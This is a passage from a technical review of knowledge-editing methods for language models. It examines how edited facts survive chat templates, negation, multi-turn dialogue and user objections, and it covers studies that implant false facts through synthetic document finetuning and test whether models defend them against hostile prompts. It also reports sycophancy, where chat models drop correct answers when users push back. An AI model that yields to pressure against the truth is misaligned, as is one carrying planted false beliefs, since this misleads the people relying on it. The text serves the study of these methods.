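GRACE doesn't change the model's weights. For each edit, it stores a key and a value. By default, the key is the vector at the last token of the edit prompt as it enters the chosen layer. The value is trained to make the model give the new answer. GRACE compares the vector at the last token of each new prompt with the stored keys. If the nearest key is within a set distance, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that key's value. Otherwise, the model answers as if it had not been edited.

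The edit prompt "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" ends with a question mark, but the same question inside the instruction ends with "A:". GRACE therefore compares vectors from two different tokens, and in nearly every case the distance between them is evidently too great for it to apply its correction. ROME and MEMIT take their key from the subject's last token, which the instruction leaves in place, and their correction shrinks gradually as the key drifts, whereas GRACE applies its correction either in full or not at all. GRACE's results on reworded questions fit this account. On CounterFact, it passed 0.8% of them in Llama-3-8b even under synthetic evaluation. A chat template also adds new tokens to the end of the prompt, so edits that GRACE computed on raw questions should fail there as well, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

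They instead attribute the low WILD scores of both GRACE and WISE mainly to the edited model adding erroneous text after a correct answer. That fits WISE, which falls from 48.2% to 10.8% when the model is allowed to keep generating. It can't be the main reason for GRACE, whose replies to the instructed question are right only 0.3% of the time even when the tester cuts them at the correct length.

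GRACE's remaining 41.2% under teacher forcing probably doesn't come from the edit either, since a model given "Horacio Copp" can predict "ola" without one. The team published no teacher-forced scores for the unedited model, so we don't know how high it would score without the edit.

### Right at first, then wrong

Yang and colleagues examined what edited models write past the point where synthetic evaluation would cut them off, and they give an example of each of three failures. Asked "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", with the target "April 1st", a model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that checks only the first two words would count this as a success, although the full answer is muddled. Asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, a model began with the target, Mary Kom, but went on to talk about boxing at the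 Olympics. In the third example, the model answered the Nobel question with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

These failures are not equally serious. The judge is instructed to mark repeated answers incorrect, so the Röntgen reply fails, although anyone who asked would have learned the right name. Park and colleagues' criterion would pass both the Röntgen reply and the Mary Kom reply as long as neither contained the old answer. ROME's loss of 22.7 points from natural stopping combines cases where the model contradicts the edit with cases where it only fails to stop, and the paper doesn't report how often each occurred.

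The editing objectives of FT-M and ROME may explain much of this, since neither specifies what should follow the target answer.

A judge can make mistakes, but so can simpler metrics. On the same replies, cut to the answer's length, ROME with the instruction scored 85.1% by token matching, 78.9% by the judge and 78.3% by exact match. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) manually checked the string matching that many recent datasets use and found that it tends to count wrong replies as right. *ScEdit* (2025), which asks edited models "how" questions as well as "what" questions, reports that all the editors it covers struggle on metrics that judge the whole text.

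### Why this is not yet a test of chat

The instruction is ordinary text with no role markers, message boundaries or system turn, and the paper doesn't mention chat templates. Of the three models, only Llama-2-7b-chat is named as a chat model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model. All the controlled tests ran on the third model, which the paper calls only "Llama-3-8b". The paper's description of it mentions multi-turn dialogue but doesn't specify whether it is the base or the instruction-tuned version.

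The missing detail affects how to interpret the results on stopping. A base model given a bare question is likely to keep generating after the answer. An instruction-tuned model in its own template has been trained to end its turn, which might remove some of the 25 points, but it might also write a longer reply with more room for errors. The overall drop doesn't depend on chat training, since the base Mistral model fell from about 93% to 38% on QAEdit, much like the Llama chat model.

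He and colleagues came closer to deployed conditions by testing twelve editors on instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, with free generation throughout. The methods that change a model's parameters performed poorly. A simple alternative that looks up the new fact and places it in the prompt did better in all their settings. But because they used free generation everywhere, their results can't show how much of the poor performance teacher forcing would have hidden.

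### What a fair test of format would hold fixed

To measure the effect of the format alone, an experimenter should make the edit once and test the same edited weights in every format. The experimenter should compare the raw question with the identical question in a user turn, with no assistant prefill, and publish the full text that reached the model, including any default system message.

Both conditions should use free generation with the same decoding settings. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, whereas chat services often sample. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that editing consistently raises a model's uncertainty, even after a single edit, so a fact that survives greedy decoding may still fail in some sampled replies.

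The stopping point is harder to equalise. The end-of-turn token is a normal part of a chat template but mostly absent from raw text, so a shared stop rule will favour one format. A workable compromise is to give both formats the same token limit and score each reply twice, once on its first answer and once as a whole. If the template lowers the first-answer score, it has weakened the edit, but if only the whole-reply score falls, the model gave the new fact and then added text that made the reply worse. The judge should record repetition separately from contradiction.

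The unedited model needs to be tested in the same formats. Its score on the edited questions shows how many points the scoring awards without any edit, and its scores on questions it already answers correctly show how much the template reduces accuracy on ordinary knowledge. If the template lowers an edited model's score by eight points and the unedited model's score on known facts by six, the edit is responsible for only about two points of the loss. Yang and colleagues note that task instructions usually improve the original Llama-3-8b, which would strengthen the case that the losses come from the edits, but they take this from Meta's report on the model and did not measure it on their own questions.

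The number of edits also has to stay small, or at least constant. After 1,000 sequential edits, MEMIT in Llama-3-8b scored zero on QAEdit under both synthetic evaluation and WILD, so changing the format could not have lowered the score further.

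## Why can a model complete an edited statement but miss the fact when given an instruction?

Yang and colleagues gave the instruction as plain text and tested each edit alone in the model. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues changed both conditions. They edited several facts about one subject together, then asked for each fact inside a chat template that began with a system message. With the best existing method for this task, the edited model completed 99.2% of the edited statements with the new fact but succeeded on only 75.5% of the chat questions. They attribute the gap to the geometry of the edited layer. Another group argues that most edits are shortcuts that never amounted to knowledge.

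### Why several facts about one subject are hard to edit

In real updates, several facts about the same subject often change together, as when a company changes its chief executive and its headquarters in the same year. CounterFact barely tests this case because it has an average of only 1.1 records per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for it called S2RKE, with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or an average of 4.9 per subject. For example, its edits to the film *Double Xposure* move it from China to Głogów County, change its date from 2012 to 1910 and lengthen it from 6,300 seconds to 7,200.

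Locate-then-edit methods do badly here because the edit prompts for the film's location and its date both begin with its name and so produce the same key, but the two facts need different values. A weight matrix gives only one output for each input, so it can't produce both. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, call this key collision. They assigned 100 new facts to a single John Smith, and the same 100 facts to 100 different people. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT succeeded on 99% of the edit prompts when the people were different and on 31% when they were all John Smith. Fine-tuning one layer did poorly in both cases, but no worse with a shared subject, succeeding on 23% with different people and 28% with John Smith.

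Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, looks for a single value vector per subject that suits all of the subject's new facts:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v[\,o_j^* \mid s, r_j\,].$$

Here $P_v$ is the model's probability when the layer's output at the subject's last token is fixed at v. On the 100 John Smith facts, merging raised success from 31% to 67%, and it works better with smaller groups. But the same vector must now work for several answers, and the rest of the model has to use the relation in the prompt to select the right answer.

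### How the chat questions worked

Liu and colleagues generated 2,000 instruction-style test queries that they had not used in editing. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model turned each edited statement into a natural question, which they then placed in an instruction. In their example, the system message reads "Your job is to answer the question. Do not explain." The user message asks for a short answer in a few words, based on the model's own knowledge, and then gives the question. Qwen's role markers surround both messages, and the assistant's turn is empty. Park and colleagues' chat experiment did not test this combination of a system prompt, a proper user turn and no assistant prefill.

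The table shows results for instruction-tuned models, averaged over five runs. The team calls the "reworded" score paraphrase and the "unrelated" score locality.

| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B, edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B, reworded | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | Llama-3.1-8B, edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% | 22.4% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 44.7% | 63.6% | 35.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 49.6% | 63.5% | 34.3% |
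| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% | 75.1% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |

RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing) is the team's own method. The methods ranked in the same order on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with MEMIT-Merge at 75.4% and RoSE at 83.2%.

The first row needs an explanation because the unedited Qwen model scores 26.0% on efficacy, which the appendix defines as the rate at which the model generates the new object. An unedited model should hardly ever do that, since the new objects are false. For example, one set of edits makes Metz the capital of Imo State, which is in Nigeria. The original S2RKE metric probably explains the score, because Duan and colleagues use CounterFact's rule, which only compares the probabilities of the new and old objects. Many S2RKE facts are dates, coordinates and durations that a model doesn't know, so it may well assign 7,200 seconds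 a higher probability than 6,300 by chance. Matching single tokens under teacher forcing could also inflate the score. In either case, the 75.5% probably overstates how often a user would see the new fact in a reply.

Accounting for the unedited model's score also changes how far apart the methods look. The unedited model scores 26.0%, so editing can add at most 74 points. MEMIT adds a third of those points, AlphaEdit half, MEMIT-Merge two thirds and RoSE four fifths.

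MEMIT's low score is weak evidence about the effect of chat, because MEMIT already fails on same-subject edits when tested on the edit prompt itself. MEMIT-Merge and RoSE give a cleaner comparison. They scored 99.2% and 98.9% on plain statements to complete, but about 24 and 12 points lower on chat questions. The chat questions change the word order, add an instruction, and add the template with its system message. The team did not score the bare question, so the template's share of the 24-point drop is unknown.

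Rewording the plain statement hurt performance more than asking the chat question did. MEMIT-Merge fell from 99.2% on the edit prompts to 55.6% on their paraphrases, which contain no question or instruction. Some of this loss comes from the benchmark, because S2RKE's paraphrases add a lot of description around the name and don't always keep the meaning. For *Double Xposure*, "is located in" becomes "is set in", which is a different fact about a film. Still, a 44-point loss on reworded statements shows that the method has a general problem with wording, and the drop on the chat question may be another case of it.

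### Tolerance and deviation

Liu and colleagues look at the output of the edited layer at the end of the subject's name. Editing pushes that output towards the optimized value v. When the name appears in a new wording, the key changes slightly, and so does the output. If the output stays near enough to v, the model should still give the new answer.

The tolerance radius, R, defines "near enough". To measure it, the team adds random noise of a given length to v, runs the original edit prompt and checks whether the model still gives the new object a probability of at least 0.9. They try ten random directions at each length and require a success rate above 90%. R is the greatest length that passes, averaged over 200 samples.

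The activation deviation, D, measures how far a new wording moves the part of the output that the edit added. If k is the key from the edit prompt and $\tilde k$ the key from a question or an instructed query, then

$$D = \lVert (W - W_0)\,\delta \rVert, \qquad \delta = \tilde k - k.$$

The hypothesis is that the model recalls the fact when D is at most R and misses it when D is larger. These are the average measurements on the two instruction-tuned models:

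| Quantity | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R, one fact per subject (MEMIT) | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| R, several facts per subject (MEMIT-Merge) | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| D with the covariance matrix C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| D with the identity matrix in place of C | 17.4 | 2.2 |

The two models' numbers are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In both columns, joint editing cuts R by a factor of four or more, to slightly less than D.

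The team argues that R shrinks because the facts pull the value vector in unrelated directions. For pairs of facts about the same subject, they computed a conflict score, which is one minus the cosine between the two facts' gradients. A score of 1 means the gradients are perpendicular, and the averages on Qwen were 0.92 to 0.96. Each fact allows some region of value vectors, and the joint solution must lie in the small space where all the regions overlap, which leaves little room for error. The shrinkage is measured, but perpendicular gradients are weak evidence for its cause, because two vectors with thousands of components are usually close to perpendicular anyway. Facts in real conflict would have gradients pointing in opposite directions, with scores near 2.

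They attribute D to C, the matrix that protects existing knowledge. On Qwen, the keys for a statement, a question and an instructed query about the same fact had cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.92, compared with 0.04 for two different subjects. They conclude that the wording barely changes the key and that the update must be magnifying a small difference. C has very small eigenvalues in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, so its inverse has very large ones there and amplifies any part of δ in those directions. They call this the covariance trap.

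Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are still 45% of their length apart. Dong and colleagues found a comparable separation when they put the relation before the name, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob". In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, keys for different relations were 10.5 apart on average, while keys for different people were about 26 apart. A question such as "Which company employs Tim Cook?" may therefore move the key a third or more of the way to another person's key, and D could be large mostly because δ is large.

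### Does the argument hold?

The mathematical part does not. Appendix A of *Beyond the Covariance Trap* sets out to show that C inflates D. Written out in full, the deviation is

$$D = \lVert (V - W_0K)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}\delta \rVert.$$

The appendix expands the inverse and assumes that $K^\top C^{-1}\delta$ is about zero, on the grounds that a change of wording has nothing to do with what the key represents. This leaves $(C + KK^\top)^{-1}\delta \approx C^{-1}\delta$, and the appendix then takes D to be about the length of $C^{-1}\delta$, which can be very large. But that last step drops the factor $(V - W_0K)K^\top$. A standard matrix identity puts it back:

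$$K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}\delta = (I + K^\top C^{-1}K)^{-1}\,K^\top C^{-1}\delta.$$

If $K^\top C^{-1}\delta$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and so is D. The assumption therefore rules out the amplification it was meant to prove. The measured value of 26.1 shows that the assumption is false, at least for this model and these queries.

C probably makes edits more sensitive to wording, since replacing it with the identity cut D by a third on Qwen and by about 15% on Llama. The size of the effect depends on how far δ overlaps with $C^{-1}k$, which has to be measured for each model.

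Liu and colleagues compare D with R because both are lengths in the same space, but equal lengths can have different effects. A single edit applies the same correction, $v - W_0k$, to every input at varying strength, so rewording the prompt changes only how much of it the model receives. R comes from noise in random directions, which in a space with thousands of dimensions has almost no component along the correction. A model could therefore keep the new fact under random noise of length 23 but lose it when the correction shrinks by 15 units. It could also be quite insensitive to a weaker correction. Scaling the correction down step by step and recording when the old answer returns would measure this sensitivity directly.

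R and D also come from different prompts. The team measured R on the original statement, where the answer directly follows the relation. In a chat, the answer starts after the assistant header, where the tolerance might be smaller, but nobody has measured it there. The appendix's example query for D contains an instruction but no role markers, so D may also miss part of the template's effect.

The paper's claim that the failure is a deterministic consequence of D exceeding R is too strong. D above R may well raise the risk of failure, but it doesn't determine the outcome in any single case. On both models, the average D exceeds the average R for joint edits, yet MEMIT-Merge still succeeds on three quarters of the chat questions. Averages hide the spread between facts, and a probability of 0.9 is a much stricter standard than the benchmark seems to apply.

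Isolated edits have an R of 92.9 on Qwen, more than three times any D that the team reports, so on this account a single edit should survive a change to instruction-style wording almost every time. The team draws that conclusion in the appendix and asks why earlier work on isolated edits had not reported the failure. Yang and colleagues had reported a milder version of it, in which single ROME and MEMIT edits lost points when the prompt was a plain-text instruction. The geometric account doesn't explain those losses, because it covers only what happens when one subject carries several edits.

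### What RoSE changes

RoSE makes two changes to MEMIT-Merge, one for each half of the diagnosis. The first replaces C with the identity matrix in the update formula. Liu and colleagues argue that other facts don't need C's protection. If the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular, $K^\top k'$ is close to zero for an unrelated key k′, and the update hardly affects it. The scores on unrelated facts support this, at 63.3% for RoSE and 64.3% for the unedited model. Similar subjects are an exception. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of around 0.5, and an edit that made Elon Musk the person who released the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which keeps C.

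Replacing MEMIT's C with the identity matrix may change both the matrix's shape and its scale. C includes the large factor λ, and an identity matrix without such a factor could make the edit stronger as well as less sensitive to wording. Testing the identity at several scales would separate the two effects.

The other change concerns the value vector. MEMIT-Merge optimizes it on one wording per fact. RoSE uses eight hand-written templates of varied linguistic form per relation, averages their gradients for each relation and then combines the relations. Because the average of several gradients is the gradient of the average loss, this amounts to training the value vector on eight wordings of every fact instead of one, though the team presents it as a tree with wordings as the leaves and relations nearer the root. With two to ten templates, R stayed above 27, up from 23.3 but still far below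 the 92.9 of isolated edits.

The comparison in the table may favor RoSE. Elsewhere, the paper uses "linguistic forms" to mean statements, questions and instructed queries. If RoSE's templates include questions or instructions, its edits used the same kind of prompt as the test, although the 2,000 test queries themselves were new. MEMIT-Merge's edits used only statements.

In the ablation, removing the identity matrix from RoSE leaves MEMIT-Merge trained on varied wordings, and removing the varied wordings leaves MEMIT-Merge with a different matrix. Both reduced versions scored above MEMIT-Merge but below full RoSE on edited and reworded facts, so the varied wordings and the matrix each account for part of the gain.

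The ablation also fits poorly with the geometric explanation. On Qwen, the identity matrix alone lowers the average D to 17.4, already below the joint R of 23.3, but adding varied wordings still improved the scores noticeably. On Llama, the identity matrix leaves D at 2.2 and R at 1.7, so the condition for success, D below R, is still not met on average. The results on both models fit a simpler explanation, that a value vector trained on several wordings works on more wordings. Park and colleagues' CoRE got much of its gain in a similar way.

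RoSE needs all the facts about a subject at once, so it can't update a person's record as news arrives. On Llama, its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

### The rival view: edits as shortcuts

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) doubt that editing installs facts at all. They compare it to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier call a panda a gibbon. The attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the desired output, and an editing method does much the same with weights. The objective doesn't require the change to depend on the meaning of the sentence, so the method could simply tie the subject's last token to the target. "Darrieux" would then lead to "English" whatever words came between them.

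They tested this by inserting the word "not". One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After the edit, a model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also edited with the negated sentence and tested with the plain one. Of the four combinations, the target is the wrong answer in the two where only one of the sentences is negated.

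The test covered nine locate-then-edit editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model received 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100, and the prompts were sentences to complete. The table shows how often the Llama model gave the edit target after MEMIT edits, measured by exact match.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
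|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |

On three of the four datasets, the word "not" makes far less difference than it should. The other eight editors and Qwen behaved similarly. The usual comparison of probabilities hides the problem almost completely. By that measure, MEMIT's CounterFact score falls only from 99.6% to 91.4% when the test includes "not".

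The group says that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets, but their own table shows otherwise for Wiki-CounterFact. There, MEMIT's edits produced the target after "is not" in only 6.2% of cases, and the other editors on Llama stayed below 9%. The group takes the lower success on plain prompts in that dataset as a sign of a trade-off between forceful editing and real semantics. But a shortcut from subject to target would also produce the target after "is not", at close to the plain-prompt rate of 77.5%. The result suggests that the sentences in a dataset matter a great deal, perhaps because only some of them allow natural continuations after "not".

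The published scores also all come from edited models, so we don't know how often the unedited Llama would complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the answer it learned in training. If it often does, the models handle negation badly in general, and edited facts are no worse in this respect than ordinary knowledge. The 2,000 edits in each model could also have made it less sensitive to small words like "not".

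The result follows partly from how the editors work. When the subject comes before the verb, "not" comes after the name. The key at "Darrieux" is therefore the same with or without "not", and the edited layer adds the same correction. Any response to "not" has to come later, from the attention and feed-forward layers that produce the next word. In the geometric account, D is zero and the edit arrives at full strength. The negation test, which shows an edit firing where it shouldn't, is therefore compatible with the measurements of D and R, which concern an edit failing to fire where it should.

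### A true-or-false question in a chat template

Liu, Xu and colleagues ran another test, closer to a chat. They put the edited fact in a user's message as a complete statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English," and used a system message to tell the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply with one word, true or false. They put the role markers of each model's template around the messages, and in the printed CounterFact example the assistant's turn already began with "Answer:". The model has to use the new fact, but the answer is no longer the target word.

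MEMIT's edits to Llama scored 98.2% on the CounterFact edit prompts and 64.6% on the true-or-false question. On Qwen the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%, and on MQuAKE they were 69.9% and 14.9%. These drops are much larger than those Yang and colleagues found when they added an instruction, although the task is different.

The scoring makes the losses look somewhat worse than they are. It excludes facts where the model did not answer true or false before the edit, and facts where it answered "true" both before and after, but it counts a switch from "true" to "false" as a failure. Scores could also be too high, since a damaged model might answer "true" to everything. EMMET on Qwen scored 74.1% on MQuAKE's true-or-false questions after succeeding on only 38.2% of the edit prompts, which is hard to explain by knowledge of the edits. True-or-false questions about unedited false statements would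 have shown the size of this bias.

Even so, the Llama result is hard to explain by a pure shortcut, because a bare link from "Darrieux" to "English" wouldn't lead the model to answer "true". Llama labelled most of the scored facts false before the edit and nearly two thirds of them true afterwards. Some of that change could be bias towards "true", but some of the edits probably did affect the model's judgement of the statement. Qwen labelled barely more than a third true after the edit, which fits the shortcut explanation better.

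### What each view predicts for a chat

Suppose a model has a single edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. On the shortcut view, asking which company employs him should work well in any format, since the question names Cook and the answer is the target word. But the model might also output "Amazon" when asked for Cook's favourite company, his former employer or the firm he would never work for. And it might not answer "no" to "Does Tim Cook still work for Apple?", because "no" was never the target.

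The geometric account also predicts success on the plain question, but its explanation is close to the shortcut account. Liu, Si and colleagues explain the huge R of isolated edits by saying that the model overfits and tends to produce the new content whenever the subject comes up, which is a shortcut. The two accounts differ on the yes-or-no question. The key at "Cook" moves no more there than in other questions, so under the geometric account the correction should arrive nearly intact, and neither D nor R gives a reason to expect worse performance. The fact-checking results, despite their flaws, lean towards the shortcut view on this point.

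When several edits share a subject, a shortcut from the name alone can't work, because the name leads to several targets and the relation has to select one. This may be the best explanation of why joint edits break so easily. It also predicts that one edited fact will sometimes leak into the answer about another. The paper on RoSE contains a possible instance. The team edited Imo State to lie in Merthyr Tydfil in Wales, with Metz as its capital, a longitude of 17 and a latitude of 48. Asked in the chat template where Imo State is, the MEMIT-Merge model replied that it is in Poland, in Silesia. The edited coordinates are in central Europe, far from Nigeria, so they may have influenced the answer. One example proves little, but counting such mix-ups across the 2,000 queries would be an easy way to test the idea.

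Some failures fit neither explanation. Liu, Si and colleagues also built a test from long conversations between fictional characters. They turned what the characters said into statements, edited these into the model five to ten at a time, and then asked 893 questions about them. Scores, which measure word overlap with the right answer, were low throughout. Qwen scored 11.3% without edits, 15.9% with MEMIT-Merge and 21.9% with RoSE. One edit recorded that a character named Caroline had moved from Sweden. When asked where Caroline had moved from, the RoSE model answered "Sweden", while the MEMIT-Merge model replied that the question did not contain any specific information. The team thinks the model treated the question as a reading exercise with the passage missing. Chat training may have taught it to respond that way to questions about people it doesn't know, and a sentence to complete would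 not prompt that response.

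## Do system prompts and follow-up questions bring the old answer back?

Most of the tests so far ask for the edited fact once. In a deployed assistant, the question may come after an operator's instructions and several other turns, and a user may object to an answer that seems strange. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of edited models in conversation.

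In one study, researchers used MEMIT to insert one false fact at a time into Llama-2-7B-chat and kept 50 edits that had worked. GPT-4 then played a user for up to five turns. It was instructed to approach the fact through related topics without giving the answer away, then ask at the end whether the old or new answer was right. Human annotators found that in 38% of the dialogues, the model gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the old one. In another 22%, it took back the new answer but didn't settle on either. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model identified him as a biologist and then contradicted itself about the book.

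With only 50 dialogues, the true reversion rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 52%. GPT-4's questions were also meant to draw out contradictions, which few users try to do, and its closing question included the old answer. The annotators found obvious fabrications in 78% of the dialogues, such as a claim that the United Kingdom borders China across the Pacific. But Llama-2-7B-chat also produces fabrications without an edit, and the paper gives no rate for the unedited model. It prints a single conversation in which the unedited model kept naming the correct author when the user doubted it.

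### What earlier turns do to an edit

In a larger experiment, Ma and colleagues tested six editors on 2,000 CounterFact edits, again one at a time. They put the edit prompt after a simulated dialogue of three to five turns about the subject. In their printed examples, the turns have plain "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels, and the edit prompt continues the assistant's last reply, so the test resembles an assistant prefill more than a user's question. In a variant, they replaced the subject with a pronoun, as in "The language of it is".

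The model answered in its own words, and the team checked the first sentence for the new answer and, separately, for the old one. Each cell below gives the rate for the new answer, then the rate for the old one, for Llama-2-7B-chat. The table omits KN, which alters individual neurons, and MEND because they often failed on the edit prompt alone.

| Editor | Edit prompt alone (new answer) | After a dialogue | After a dialogue, with a pronoun | After the user objects |
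|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% | 56.7% / 20.0% | 27.1% / 22.7% | 16.9% / 40.7% |
| MEMIT | 99.9% | 81.6% / 9.7% | 44.7% / 15.4% | 24.2% / 33.9% |
| SERAC | 100.0% | 69.8% / 9.5% | 9.2% / 32.8% | 9.0% / 40.8% |
| IKE | 99.7% | 93.6% / 7.4% | 89.5% / 8.1% | 1.3% / 49.3% |

Length alone doesn't seem to harm ROME and MEMIT. When the team inserted an unrelated exchange, such as a hotel booking, into the dialogue, MEMIT's success rate fell by one point and ROME's rose by one. A Wikipedia passage about the subject, with the old answer removed, lowered MEMIT's success rate to 81.2%, about as much as the dialogue did. Park and colleagues' later experiment is consistent with this, since a single sentence related to the old answer lowered MEMIT's success rate almost as much on a newer Llama model.

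Replacing the subject's name with a pronoun weakens the edit more. ROME and MEMIT apply their correction where the name appears. If the question uses a pronoun, the name appears only earlier in the dialogue, so the model has to carry the new answer farther, past other material about the subject. This may explain why MEMIT fell from 81.6% to 44.7%, though the odd wording of the test sentences probably contributed. Users often refer back to things with pronouns, so this is a more common risk than a hostile question.

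The low rates of reversion on CounterFact may also make the edits look more robust than they are, because a model can't go back to an answer it never had. The unedited Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 31.8% of the CounterFact statements with the true answer, or 57.0% when the prompt included worked examples. Ma and colleagues also found that edits to well-known subjects were less robust. On reworded prompts, success for the subjects with the most Wikipedia views was about 14 points below average for ROME and 11 for MEMIT.

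### What happens when the user objects

The last column of the table combines two prompts. One says that the answer can't be right and is clearly something else, and asks the model to rethink. In the other, the user names the old answer and insists on it, and the prompt then supplies a reply for the model that agrees with the user and apologises for the confusion. The model gives its own answer only after this scripted reply.

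The prompt with the scripted apology hardly tests the edit, since it already contains the old answer and a concession. For every editor, the old answer appears in fewer than half of the replies, with the highest rates at 49.3% for IKE and 49.1% for KN. If these figures average the two prompts, then for these two editors the scripted apology most likely brought the old answer back nearly always, and the plain objection almost never did. Much of the measured reversion would then be the model repeating the answer from its prompt.

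The plain objection has its own problem, because a compliant model will name a different answer when told that the answer is something else. MEMIT's two rates add up to 58.1%, so at least 41.9% of its replies named neither the new answer nor the old one. We can't tell from these rates how many replies contained both answers, because such a reply counts towards both.

Ma and colleagues didn't put the same objections to an unedited model about facts it knew. Chat models often back down when users disagree, even when the models are right, which researchers call sycophancy, so part of the loss may have nothing to do with editing. On the 13-billion-parameter version of the chat model, 58.7% of MEMIT's replies to the objections still had the new answer, more than twice as many as on the smaller model, although MEMIT did worse on the larger model in every other test. This suggests that how easily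 the unedited model backs down matters a good deal.

In one of the paper's side experiments, which fine-tuned a single layer with FT-M, 90.6% of edits survived a related passage and 85.7% survived the use of a pronoun, but only 7.1% survived an objection. An edit that resists distracting text can therefore still fail when a user doubts it, and this weakness isn't limited to locate-then-edit methods. In another side experiment, an edited model first had to work out which fact the user's message asked about, write it as a short sentence to complete, and then answer. This raised ROME's success after an objection from 16.9% to 75.5%. The prompt's worked examples included one of the team's own objections, so the gain may not carry over to other wordings. Still, the edit was evidently intact in the weights, since the model gave the new answer again after writing a sentence much like the edit prompt.

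In HalluEditBench, where the edits correct real mistakes by the model, Huang and colleagues challenged edited models for longer. After a model answered a question, they told it for up to ten turns that its answer was wrong, and counted "Yes" replies as a sign that it stood by the correction. They tested seven editing methods on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. The method that places the new fact in the prompt was less robust than the others, which agrees with IKE's 1.3% in the table. A fact in the prompt is one claim in the conversation, and the user's objection is a more recent one. But the "Yes" count is a crude measure, because a model that agrees with everything would score perfectly, and a "No" doesn't show which answer the model would give instead.

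### Edits compared with facts learned from documents

Another line of research tries to implant facts that a model will defend. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and similar texts that take a false fact for granted, and the target model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt that asserts the fact. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, ranging from plausible news to violations of basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For the system prompt, they had another model write 20 persuasive versions and kept the best.

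Document training is much more expensive than a weight edit. Each fact took 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens), which cost about $80 to write.

The models faced three challenges. In the first, a hostile instruction told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from "common sense and first principles". In the second, the model had to find what was false in a text that assumed the implanted fact. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

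The document-trained models mostly kept their facts. The hostile instruction lowered their belief only slightly, and in the debates they often argued back, citing supporting details from the invented story. Models given the fact in a system prompt answered ordinary questions well but often abandoned it under challenge. Blatantly false facts were fragile even after document training. The model trained on the false law of gravity held both answers. It used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

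AlphaEdit did badly throughout, even before anyone challenged the model, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a successful edit would survive a challenge. The task also suited AlphaEdit poorly, because Slocum and colleagues implanted whole stories, which they had to split into many single-sentence edits with long subjects. They explain that an edit on a long subject phrase attaches to the surrounding words as well as the subject. Many of the sentences must also have shared a subject, which leads to key collisions. A fairer test would be to edit one short fact, such as Tim Cook's employer, and then run the same challenges.

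The judge decided whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the team dropped ambiguous replies. If a model started giving both answers, or neither, some of those replies would therefore be left out instead of lowering the score.

The push-back test in Sutradhar and Roger (2026), *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, comes closest to what an ordinary sceptical user might write. The user first asks what the model knows about a claim and whether it is accurate. The user then asks "Are you sure?" and says that reliable sources contradict the answer. In the last message, the user says that authoritative references state the opposite and tells the model to correct itself. Neither rebuttal names the true answer, so the model has to recall it to return to it. An attempt succeeds only if the model asserts the false fact at the start and still asserts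 it after both rebuttals.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B, with 25 false facts and eight attempts per fact. Models trained on documents about one fact held out better under pressure than a model given the fact in its system prompt, even when that model had been trained on thousands of other facts to treat such facts as its own knowledge. The score doesn't distinguish facts the model never accepted from facts it gave up under pressure, and the experiment didn't test any locate-then-edit method.

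It also shows that some replies give the new answer but attribute it to the prompt, a distinction that a count of new and old answers would miss. When the untrained Qwen3-8B received a false fact in its system prompt, it went along with the fact in 30% of replies, naming the prompt as the source in 22% and not naming it in 8%. An operator might accept the attributed replies, but in them the model is reporting a claim that it may not hold itself.

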